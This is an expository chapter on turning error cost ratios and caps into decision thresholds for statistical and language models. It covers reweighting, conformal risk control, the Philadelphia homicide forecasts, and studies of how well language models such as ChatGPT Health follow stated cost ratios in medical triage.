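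## Building the cost ratio into a predictive model

Once officials have chosen a cost ratio, a developer can build it into a model by training the model as usual and then moving the decision threshold, or by changing the training so that errors on positive cases count for more. If officials have chosen an error cap instead, the developer needs a different method, called conformal risk control.

### Three ways to apply a 10:1 ratio

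Suppose a hospital has chosen a ratio of 10:1 for its triage model, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The most direct approach is to train a model that estimates probabilities, check their calibration on patients the model has not seen, and apply the 9.1% threshold. If the hospital later changes its ratio, the developer only has to change the threshold.

Some learning methods give only a yes or a no, with an effective threshold of 50%. Elkan proved that a developer can correct for this by changing the balance of the training data. To move the effective threshold from t₀ to t, the developer multiplies the number of negative cases by

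**t / (1 − t) × (1 − t₀) / t₀**

With t at 1/11 and t₀ at 1/2, the result is one tenth. The developer can give each non-emergency a tenth of its usual weight or keep only a random tenth of the non-emergencies. Including each emergency ten times has the same effect without discarding data.

| Emergencies per 100 similar patients | Share after non-emergencies get a tenth of the weight | Answer at 50% |
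|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 / (5 + 9.5) = 34% | Stay at home |
| 9.1 | 9.1 / (9.1 + 9.1) = 50% | Borderline |
| 20 | 20 / (20 + 8) = 71% | Send in |

The third approach changes the *loss*, the penalty that a learning method adds up over past cases and tries to minimize. The developer multiplies the penalty for each emergency by ten. This has the same effect on the total as including each emergency ten times in the data, so for methods that work this way, weighting the loss is equivalent to weighting the data.

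Reweighting inflates the model's risk scores. A patient with a 20% risk now gets a score of 71%, which should not be shown to a doctor as a probability. To recover the real risk, the developer divides the odds by ten. A score of 71% means odds of 2.5 to 1, and a tenth of that is 0.25 to 1, or a 20% risk. A developer who applies the 9.1% threshold directly to the reweighted scores counts the cost ratio twice. The model would then send in anyone with a real risk above 1%, as if the hospital had chosen a ratio of 100:1. This could easily happen if one team trains the model and another sets the threshold.

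Elkan's second formula adjusts probabilities when a condition becomes more or less common. Suppose 10% of the callers used to train the hospital's model had an emergency, but only 1% do at another service that wants to use it. If the model gives a caller there a 20% risk, the adjusted risk is about 2.2%, and the caller should stay at home. The adjustment assumes that emergencies look the same in both places, and that non-emergencies do too.

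### When the three approaches differ

*Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal* (Maloof, 2003) compares three approaches in one domain: resampling, moving the threshold and adjusting the costs. All three gave classifiers on the same ROC curve, so none offered a better trade-off between misses and false alarms.

The approaches can give different results when the model is too simple for the problem. For example, a triage form might have room for only one question and be tested on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an emergency.

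| Question | Emergencies flagged | Others flagged | Total errors | Harm at 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have chest pain? | 60 | 40 | 80 | 440 |
| Do you have any new severe symptom? | 90 | 200 | 210 | 300 |

Training for accuracy selects the chest pain question. Moving the threshold afterwards doesn't help, because the form can only separate people with chest pain from people without it. Training with the 10:1 weights selects the other question and results in about a third less harm. A model with room for both questions would not have this problem, so the choice of approach matters less for large, flexible models with plenty of data.

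Some methods hardly respond to reweighting. A Bayesian classifier models emergencies and other cases separately, so reweighting changes only its estimate of how common emergencies are. A decision tree divides patients by one question after another, and training selects the questions that best separate emergencies from other cases. Elkan shows that one common way of scoring the questions gives the same tree whatever the balance of cases, and that with the others the effect is usually small. However, many tree methods then prune branches that seem to add little. If emergencies are rare, pruning can leave a tree that classifies every patient as routine.

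For these methods, Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards through the threshold. This seems the best default for decision support in general because it keeps the probability separate from the cost ratio, but it needs good probabilities. Elkan notes that the simplest Bayesian classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and suggests setting their threshold by testing on real cases instead of using the formula.

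### Costs that vary from case to case

In Elkan's example of a bank that suspects fraud, the costs vary with the size of the payment. Blocking a fraudulent card payment is worth $20 to the bank, while blocking a genuine one loses it $20 in goodwill. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should block a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $2,000 payment if it is above about 3%.

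Babii and colleagues extend this to any decision whose costs depend on known facts about the case. The threshold formula is the same, but it uses each person's own costs. If a miss would do 10 units of harm with either of two defendants, but wrongly detaining the first would do 2 units and wrongly detaining the second would do 6, their thresholds are 17% and 38%.

In training, the developer weights each past case by how much worse a wrong decision would have been than a right one. Babii and colleagues prove that this leads towards the best decisions for several standard methods, including logistic regression (which combines the inputs into one weighted sum) and neural networks. The proof holds even if the real probabilities don't follow the shape that logistic regression assumes.

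A 2021 draft of their paper tests the method on the Broward County defendants. The cost of detaining someone depended on the length of detention, and the cost of releasing someone who reoffended depended on the type of crime. The total cost was 6,680 with ordinary logistic regression and 5,909 with the weighted version, about 12% less. The weighted version detained 28 more people who went on to reoffend and 38 more who did not. A weighted neural network reduced the total further, to 5,442. The ordinary model ignored costs, so the comparison supports using them but cannot show that weighting works better than moving the threshold.

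The draft also counts both errors twice as heavily for Black defendants as for others. This leaves their threshold unchanged, because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the two weights, so the doubling protects them less than it may seem to. It mainly makes the model fit their cases more closely. To change who goes to jail, a designer has to change the ratio. If a miss has a weight of 10 for everyone, but a false alarm has a weight of 2 for one group and 1 for everyone else, the thresholds are 17% and 9%. Two people with a 12% risk could then get different recommendations because of their race, which anti-discrimination law may forbid even when the aim is to help.

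Costs that vary by case can also introduce unintended unfairness. If a designer measures the harm of detention by lost earnings, jailing an unemployed person appears to do little harm, so the threshold for detaining that person falls.

### The Philadelphia homicide forecasts

Philadelphia's probation department asked for a 10:1 cost ratio in its homicide forecasts. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe how they used records of more than 66,000 cases to predict who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years.

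Of the 30,000 people in the training data, 322 (about 1.1%) faced such a charge. Logistic regression with the usual 50% threshold flagged only two people, one of them correctly.

Berk and colleagues therefore used a *random forest*, which trains hundreds of decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. To build in the 10:1 ratio, they controlled how many positive and negative cases went into each sample. They could not calculate the right mix exactly, so they adjusted it by trial and error and judged the result by counting errors. When each person in the training data was classified using only trees that had not been trained on that person's data, the forest made 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses, or about 9.5 false alarms per miss. Berk and colleagues describe this as "very close to the target cost ratio of 10 to 1".

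They then tried the forest on people who had played no part in the training.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with homicide or attempted homicide | 147 | 198 |
| Not charged | 2,193 | 30,652 |

In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, a 2009 letter to the journal, the medical statistician Paul Seed objected that having ten times as many false alarms as misses does not mean that a model weights a miss ten times as heavily. A model that did would use a threshold of 1/11, which minimizes total harm when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

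By the officials' ratio, which counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 10, using the forest's forecasts did more harm in the test than ignoring them. The forest's errors add up to 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 people, for a total of 3,450.

Flagging prevents 147 misses and causes 2,193 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2,193 / 147 = 14.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Seed gives the same break-even point, about 15:1. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the forecasts would reduce total harm by 36%.

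His letter contains some errors, but none affects the main argument. He counts 348 cases instead of 345, which makes the total for flagging nobody 3,480. He also gives the share of true cases among people flagged in the training data as 12%, but 137 of 1,901 is 7.2%. The second error matters more because 12% is above the 9.1% threshold, which would make the forest look consistent with the 10:1 ratio.

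### A check that needs only the error table

Anyone with a table like Philadelphia's can run this check without seeing the model. If everyone the model flags has a risk above the threshold, the share of true cases among them must also be above it, apart from chance variation. In the Philadelphia test, 147 of the 2,340 people flagged (6.3%) were true cases. That is below the 9.1% threshold, so the forest must have flagged many people whose risk was too low for a 10:1 ratio.

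A model can pass this check and still have the wrong threshold. If half the people flagged have a 30% risk and half have a 2% risk, the average is 16%, but at a 10:1 ratio the second half should not have been flagged. A stricter check covers only the people the model barely flagged, whose risk should be close to the threshold. This requires the model's scores as well as the table.

Some of the 2,340 people probably had a risk above 9.1%, so failing the check also doesn't mean the department should have flagged nobody. Flagging only those people would have done less harm than either policy. Seed suggests comparing the forest with a carefully built logistic regression that uses the 9.1% threshold. The original comparison was unfair to logistic regression because it used a 50% threshold.

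A ratio of error counts depends on the mix of cases, as in the earlier court example, so it can't replace this check. Setting B in the triage example had almost the same ratio of errors as the Philadelphia forest.

| | Triage, setting B | Philadelphia test |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 108 | 2,193 |
| Misses | 10 | 198 |
| False alarms per miss | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| True cases among those flagged | 45% | 6.3% |
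| Harm at 10:1 | 208 | 4,173 |
| Harm at 10:1 if the system flagged nobody | 1,000 | 3,450 |

Minimising harm does not require misses and false alarms to do equal total harm. The totals are equal when, for example, a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and false alarms outnumber misses by ten to one.

### What a false alarm meant in Philadelphia

The forecasts were for people already living in the community, so a false alarm did not mean keeping someone in prison without need, as Seed assumes. According to Berk and colleagues, those flagged could join a special unit in which each officer supervised fewer than 20 people, compared with the usual 150 to 200. The unit also offered therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills. Officials did not find false alarms especially troubling, partly because people flagged by mistake were likely to commit other serious crimes.

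That makes a ratio above 15:1 quite plausible. If the officials really thought a missed killing was 30 times as bad as some unnecessary supervision and therapy, the forecasts were worth using, and the mistake was in the number they gave. *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009) used a ratio of about 20:1 for similar forecasts, which also covered people at risk of being killed. At 20:1, the weighted errors in the Philadelphia test would total 6,153, compared with 6,900 for flagging nobody.

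The officials' satisfaction with the forecasts doesn't resolve the question. They knew that people in the flagged group were about eight times as likely as average to face a homicide charge, but eight times a very small risk can still be below the threshold. They also said they would have been satisfied with results from models built for any cost ratio between 7:1 and 12:1. If the developers had told them that flagging would cause about 15 false alarms for each miss it prevented, they could have decided whether that was acceptable.

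Closer supervision may also do more harm than the officials assumed. People on probation in Philadelphia could go to prison for breaking a condition, for example by missing an appointment. An officer supervising 20 people will presumably notice a larger share of these breaches than an officer supervising 200.

### Later versions of the tool

Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, describe three later models, which the department used from 2009 onwards to assess every new case. These models sorted people into high, moderate and low risk. "High risk" covered murder, attempted murder, robbery, aggravated assault and sexual crimes. They write that the models that predicted only murder never made live forecasts, although the 2009 paper describes a special unit already overseeing the people its forecasts identified.

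The department's leaders initially asked for a 10:1 ratio again. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, which was only about 15% of cases. After several attempts, the developers arrived at a model with 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses. Barnes and Hyatt divide the false alarms by the misses to report a "cost ratio" of 2.6, and say the agency considered a miss slightly more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

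This repeats the mistake Seed had pointed out, and Barnes co-wrote the 2009 paper. It also presents a staffing limit as a judgement about harm. The leaders had run out of officers, but they had not necessarily changed their minds about how bad a missed attack was.

The new model passes the simple check by a wider margin. Of the 18,812 cases it put in the high-risk group, 7,112 (37.8%) led to a charge for a serious offence within two years. The other 11,700 did not, so flagging the group is worthwhile at any cost ratio above 11,700 / 7,112, or about 1.6:1. The ratio the model actually applies could be well above that, because it depends on the risk of the people just above the cutoff, not the group's average risk.

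These figures come from the data used to build the model, although each tree made predictions only for cases it had not seen. When Barnes and Hyatt tested the model on cases from 2001, it identified only 35% of the people who later committed a serious offence, compared with 61% in the original data. Even after five years, only 36% of the people it put in the high-risk group had committed one, so the share after two years must have been lower. A model that seems to follow a given ratio in the data used to build it may not do so on other cases.

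### Setting a cap on misses

Officials who don't want to name a ratio may prefer to promise that the system will miss no more than 5% of emergencies. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for setting a threshold that meets such a limit on average. The method works with any model that gives each patient a score, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

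Suppose the hospital has records of 200 past emergencies that it did not use for training.

1. The developer runs the model on all 200 and records their scores.
2. Starting with a threshold so low that the model flags everyone, the developer raises it step by step and counts how many of the 200 the model now misses.
3. The developer stops at the highest threshold that satisfies the following condition.

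**(misses + 1) / (number of past emergencies + 1) ≤ cap**

With 200 emergencies and a 5% cap, the model may miss at most 9. The calculation adds one more emergency and counts it as a miss, to allow for the possibility that the model will miss the next one. Nine misses therefore give 10/201, or 4.98%. Ten misses would be exactly 5% of the 200, but they give 11/201, or 5.5%, which is over the cap.

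The formula also gives the amount of data a cap needs. With 19 past emergencies, the model must catch all of them. With fewer than 19, no threshold satisfies the condition, and the only safe policy is to send everyone in. If 1% of callers have an emergency, collecting 200 emergencies requires following up about 20,000 callers. An asylum authority will probably never have 200 confirmed cases of persecution.

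Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, where a miss is a part of the growth that the model fails to mark. They capped misses at 10% and used 1,000 images to set the threshold. The model missed 9.9% on average over 1,000 trials.

A cap on misses does not limit false alarms, but a better model can meet the same cap with far fewer of them. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) describes a way to include the cap in training. In tumour images, this reduced the false alarm rate by 23% to 42% on average compared with setting the threshold only after training, while still meeting the cap. These rates are for parts of an image, so the gain may be different for decisions about whole patients.

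### What the promise covers

The guarantee is an average over both the next patient and the 200 past emergencies the hospital happened to have. If many hospitals used the method, each with its own 200 emergencies, their miss rates would average just under 5%. But about 45% of the hospitals would have a true miss rate above 5%, and about one in twenty would have a rate above 7.7%. A hospital that wanted to be 90% sure its own rate was no higher than 5% could allow only 5 misses among its 200 emergencies, so it would need a lower threshold and would have more false alarms.

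The average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 160 of the 200 emergencies were in younger patients and 40 were in patients over 80. If the model misses 3 of the younger patients and 6 of the older ones, it meets the cap with 9 misses, but it misses about 2% of emergencies in the younger group and 15% in the older one.

The hospital can apply the cap to each group separately. It could then miss at most 7 of the 160 younger patients and 1 of the 40 older ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a single threshold can satisfy several caps at once if the developer uses the most cautious threshold that any of the caps requires. Each group needs its own past emergencies, and a hospital that divides its patients by age, sex and language will soon have groups with fewer than 19.

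No division into groups gives a guarantee for one particular patient. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) tries to get closer by adapting the method to individual images, but the standard guarantee it starts from is still an average over all images. A doctor should not tell a patient that there is only a 5% chance the system has missed their emergency, because the cap applies across many emergencies and this patient may have symptoms that the model almost always misses.

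The promise also depends on future emergencies being like past ones. If a new disease arrives, or people start phoning earlier with milder symptoms, the true miss rate can be well above the cap. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction for when the mix of patients changes but patients with the same symptoms still have the same risk. The developer gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new patients. This requires knowing how the mix has changed, which the developer can estimate from new patients without knowing their outcomes.

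If emergencies become rarer but look the same as before, a cap on misses holds without correction, while probabilities need adjusting. But keeping the same cap can lead to decisions that nobody would choose. In the triage example, a 5% cap requires setting C no matter how rare emergencies are. When only 10 callers in 1,000 have an emergency, choosing C over B implies a cost ratio of at least 158:1, although no official has decided that a miss is that bad. A developer who uses a cap should therefore regularly calculate the implied cost ratio and show it to the people who set the cap.

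### Caps on other kinds of error

The method works for misses because lowering the threshold can only reduce them. Many other measures can rise or fall when the threshold moves in one direction. For example, Philadelphia's officials might have wanted to cap the share of flagged people who were false alarms. Raising the threshold usually lowers that share, but can increase it if the next people removed from the list are true cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under the standard method, such measures can exceed the cap by almost any amount.

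Several papers from 2026 address this problem. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee still roughly holds if the chosen threshold is *stable*, meaning that adding or removing one past case would hardly change the result. In a test on photographs, the target was at least 90% accuracy for a model that answered only when it was confident enough. With 1,000 past cases, the estimated allowance for instability was only 0.6 percentage points.

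*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a limit on how far the error can exceed the cap when the developer chooses from a fixed list of thresholds. With *m* thresholds and *n* past cases, the limit is of the order of √(log *m* / *n*). For 100 thresholds, it is about 7 percentage points with 1,000 cases, which would make a 5% cap almost meaningless in the worst case, and about 2 points with 10,000 cases. The gap between these limits and the 0.6 points in the photograph test suggests that developers should measure stability on their own data before relying on such a cap.

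*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to systems that choose between actions. It limits the risk of a new policy by using data from one known to be safe. Here too, the expected harm may rise or fall as the developer adjusts the limit.

The theory of stability also helps a developer who prefers a threshold to a cap. Angelopoulos uses it to correct scores from COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case, using 1,000 of the 6,787 Broward County records in his dataset. The correction makes the average predicted rate of reoffending match the real rate for Black, white and Hispanic defendants and for men and women, all at once. Without it, one threshold can apply different cost ratios to different groups. If a group's scores are 10 percentage points too high, a 50% threshold means detaining its members at a real risk of 40%, which implies a ratio of 1.5:1 for them and 1:1 for everyone else.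 The correction only fixes averages, so the developer still has to check calibration near the threshold.

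## Giving the cost ratio to a language model

A developer usually has to choose a threshold before a statistical model can recommend anything, but a language model will advise a patient to stay at home or go to hospital even if nobody has chosen one. To make that advice follow a particular cost ratio, a developer can state the ratio in the prompt, ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold in separate software, or train the model to apply the ratios it receives. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from emergency triage, beginning with a test in which nobody stated a ratio.

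### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 patient scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex and including or omitting a friend's misleading comment and an obstacle to care such as poor insurance. The service had to assign each of the 960 cases to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

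Three physicians judged 64 of the cases to be clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed 33 of them (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 83 of the 128 cases that patients could have managed at home, but sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

All 64 emergencies were variants of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the misses for each condition, along with results for four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested separately.

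| Emergency | Missed, with test results or examination findings | Missed, with symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The service missed 17% of all 192 emergencies. The 52% figure covers only two conditions, which are dangerous because of how they may develop, so it is a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies in general.

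The supplement's figures also imply that about 35 of the roughly 50 false alarms were patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Most false alarms therefore sent someone to hospital a day or two early, while a miss left someone at home with a worsening asthma attack. That difference makes a high cost ratio easy to defend.

The service's explanations suggest it detected some of the danger. In one asthma case, its explanation described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Requiring proof sets a very high threshold. At a ratio of 10:1, a 9.1% chance of an emergency would have been enough to send the patient to the emergency department. When the physicians had accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health recommended the less urgent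 option 73% of the time.

The service can also show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. An unnecessary banner does almost no harm, while a missing one may contribute to a death, so any reasonable cost ratio would put the threshold close to zero. But the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses to patients who described suicidal thoughts. For a patient who had thought about taking pills, it appeared all 16 times when the message gave only symptoms and history, and never when the researchers added normal blood results. A fixed rule that always shows the banner would be safer here than letting the software decide.

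### Replies and criticism

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), a spokesperson said that the company had designed the service for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access while work on safety continued. OpenAI released the service to adults in the United States on 23 July, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026).

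Conversation does not necessarily solve the problem. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed invented medical scenarios with AI tools. Only 43% made the right decision about what to do next. When one participant wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", the AI advised going to the emergency room. When another described the same life-threatening condition without that phrase, the AI suggested taking aspirin and staying at home. OpenAI replied that the experiment had used an older version of ChatGPT.

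A more detailed criticism concerns the required answer format. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the original 60 vignettes. They varied whether the message kept its original structured wording or was worded as a patient might write it, and whether the model had to choose one of the four levels or could answer freely. The table shows how often the models missed the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies.

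| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | One of four letters only | 21% |

Two language models scored the free-text answers by matching each to one of the four levels. They matched every free-text "miss" to seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but much of this advice was more urgent. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient could not check them. None of the four levels covers this conditional advice, which is a way of waiting for better evidence, and a good one if the patient has a test kit at home and the result takes minutes.

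Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They also withdrew a broader claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. A physician who audited some of the answers disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. If that physician is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses no longer count, leaving 5 misses in 32 cases of ketoacidosis. The original label has more support because three physicians assigned it independently using clinical guidelines, but the disagreement shows how much a miss rate can depend on one or two labels.

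The answer format can change the model's operating point even if the stated priorities stay the same, so a hospital should test the cost ratio in the format its patients will see.

### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

Yamin and colleagues reused the same cases to find out whether failures like these come from misjudging the danger or from weighing the two errors badly. For every case, they asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care immediately, without mentioning costs. In a separate conversation, they asked it for a yes-or-no decision about going to the emergency department.

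The study tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini), Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and DeepSeek (V4 Pro and V4 Flash). Each model ran at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total. The main analysis used 576 cases, 64 of them emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which the physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant an emergency department.

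The researchers asked the model for each decision once without stating priorities and then with each of seven cost ratios. One ratio weighted the two errors equally, three made a missed emergency 5, 10 or 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and three did the reverse. For a ratio of 10:1, they assigned a cost of 10 to a missed emergency and 1 to an unnecessary visit in the prompt, and told the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. The seven ratios correspond to thresholds from 1% to 99%.

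Yamin and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The models scored 0.95 to 0.99, so they nearly always gave emergencies higher probabilities than non-emergencies. The researchers conclude that the differences in how many emergencies the models caught came mostly from the models' unstated priorities, not their diagnostic ability.

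These scores depend on the same two conditions as the original miss rate. A second analysis counted 640 of 1,248 cases as emergencies, including strokes and other textbook cases as well as the uncertain cases that the first analysis had left out. The scores fell to between 0.86 and 0.94, which is still good, and they are better evidence that the models can rank a wide range of patients.

However, priorities do not explain every difference between models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models' answers to respiratory questions, with 150 answers from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4.7% of its answers and too much in 5.3%. Grok 4.1 recommended too little in 13.3% and too much in 7.3%. Grok made more errors of both kinds, so on these figures no cost ratio would make it the better choice.

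### How closely the models followed a stated ratio

Stating a ratio generally moved decisions in the intended direction. Across the seven ratios, the models' decisions covered most of the ROC curve, and they caught nearly every emergency at the most cautious settings. To see how closely each model followed its instructions, Yamin and colleagues compared the stated ratio with the implied cost ratio, which they estimated from the model's probabilities and decisions in all 1,248 cases.

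| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every reasoning level | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at every reasoning level | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Barely moved |

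A partial response can matter a great deal when the ratio is high. Suppose a hospital states a ratio of 100:1, but the model behaves as if it were 30:1. Its threshold is then 3.2% instead of 1%, so it advises a patient with a 2% risk to stay at home. An administrator who reads the prompt would have no reason to suspect this. The configurations that barely responded to the stated ratio are a greater concern because they are also cheap to run, and therefore attractive for a busy triage line.

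Stating the threshold directly, for example by telling the model to answer yes at a probability of 0.09 or more, gave similar results. The models that ignored the ratio were therefore not simply failing to convert it into a threshold.

The paper describes its instructions as plain language, but the sample prompt is close to a formula, with numerical costs and a request to minimise expected cost. The results therefore provide little evidence about looser instructions such as "err on the side of caution".

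### Was the missing ratio to blame?

GPT-5-mini is reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. When the researchers gave it a cost ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the larger set of cases, the share rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues argue that an unstated preference against unnecessary referrals can explain much of ChatGPT Health's failure.

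They caution that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false alarm rate, which no choice of cost ratio can explain. This suggests that the service was also making inconsistent decisions. The gap was much smaller on the larger set of cases.

The second caveat is that nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the service as it was tested. That version is no longer available, and the company has not disclosed the service's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or safeguards. GPT-5-mini is a reasonable but inexact substitute, since its decisions matched the service's published answers more closely than the other models' decisions did.

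Another result from the study makes this explanation less certain. Without a stated ratio, every configuration, including those of GPT-5-mini, still treated misses as worse than false alarms, given its own probabilities. Leaving out the ratio therefore doesn't by itself make GPT-5-mini reluctant to send people to hospital. OpenAI's hidden instructions may have contributed to the failure, and so may the four-level answer format, since the later study asked only for a yes or a no. There is strong evidence that stating a ratio can greatly reduce misses, but weaker evidence that a missing ratio caused this particular failure.

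### Applying the threshold outside the model

A hospital can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare it with a threshold, so that it doesn't rely on the model to follow a ratio. The software applies the threshold the same way every time, and an auditor can read it in the code.

This method depends on the model's probabilities, and most models in the triage study gave poorly calibrated ones. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the threshold by testing candidates on local cases that clinicians have reviewed. Suppose a hospital wants a ratio of 5:1 and has 200 such cases.

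| Probability stated by the model | Patients | Emergencies | Actual share of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 30% | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 60% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The usual formula gives a threshold of 16.7%. Applying it directly to the model's stated probabilities would mean sending in everyone at 30% or above, which causes 72 false alarms and one miss, for a total harm of 77. But the patients with a stated probability of 30% have only a 6% risk. Sending in only those at 60% or above causes 25 false alarms and four misses, for a total harm of 45. The best threshold for this model is therefore between 30% and 60%, for example 45%.

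The hospital could instead put the equivalent ratio in the prompt, which for a threshold of 45% is about 1.2:1. Anyone who read that prompt would conclude that the hospital hardly cared about missed emergencies, when it wanted 5:1. Keeping the threshold in separate software makes it easier to record both numbers and explain why they differ.

Adjusting the threshold this way works only while the model ranks patients well and its stated probabilities keep the same relationship to real risk. The hospital has to repeat the exercise when the vendor updates the model or the mix of patients changes. It also needs enough emergencies among the reviewed cases, since moving two or three of them could change the best threshold in this example. Very high ratios are also a problem if a model gives only rough probabilities. For example, a model that never states a risk below 5% would send every patient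 in under a 1% threshold.

### Training a small model to apply stated costs

Some organisations run a smaller model on their own computers because they cannot send confidential records to a large commercial model or cannot afford to. In October 2026, another study by Yamin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning (further training on examples) could teach such models to make decisions that match their own probabilities. It covered six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

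The 200 cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. Each case appeared with five cost ratios, from 1:10 to 10:1, and in eight wordings. One described an intervention, another an insurance policy and another a bet, but the threshold for a given ratio was the same in all eight.

Before training, the models made two kinds of error. When they answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Their probabilities also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, by about 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence about the case was the same. Suppose a model puts a student's risk of dropping out at 8%, then raises it to 24% when told that a missed dropout is ten times as bad as unnecessary support. That ratio already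 lowers the threshold for recommending support to 9.1%. By raising the probability as well, the model in effect counts the ratio twice, and it recommends support that its original estimate of 8% would not justify. Asking for the probability in a separate conversation, before any mention of costs, prevents this double counting.

To build the training examples, the researchers asked each model for its probability five times without mentioning costs and averaged the answers. They then trained the model to repeat that average probability when costs were present and to choose the action that followed from it. One version used short answers, and another used written reasoning that included the cost calculation.

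### Transfer to new subjects and new wordings

The researchers left five of the 20 subjects out of the training. Short-answer training transferred well to the omitted subjects. For five of the six models, the share of decisions that contradicted the stated probability was within three percentage points of the share on the subjects used in training, and the sixth model did better on the omitted subjects.

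The trained models did worse on new wordings. When the training left out a whole type of wording, such as both versions that involved a bet or a contract, the models trained on short answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. They did better when the training included a similar wording. With written reasoning, the three strongest models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions on familiar wordings. But on entirely new types of wording, three of the six models using written reasoning did worse after training than before it.

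The stability of the probabilities followed the opposite pattern. After short-answer training, the unwanted shift fell to between 2 and 12 percentage points. A new wording added at most 2 points, but a new subject made the shift two to three times as large.

A hospital can manage weak transfer to new wordings by always using a prompt wording that appeared in the training. Using a model trained on loans and machine failures for decisions about patients is a greater concern, because the model may follow the cost ratio correctly but change its probability estimate when the stakes change.

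The training makes a model consistent without making it accurate. A model that badly underestimates a risk learns to repeat the same wrong figure and act on it. The training never used real outcomes as targets, so a hospital would still have to check the probabilities against its own records.

### Declining to decide when a cost is missing

In half of the cases, Yamin and colleagues also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant detail of similar length. In the student example, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. Without that cost, the threshold can't be calculated, so the model should give a probability, name the missing cost and make no recommendation.

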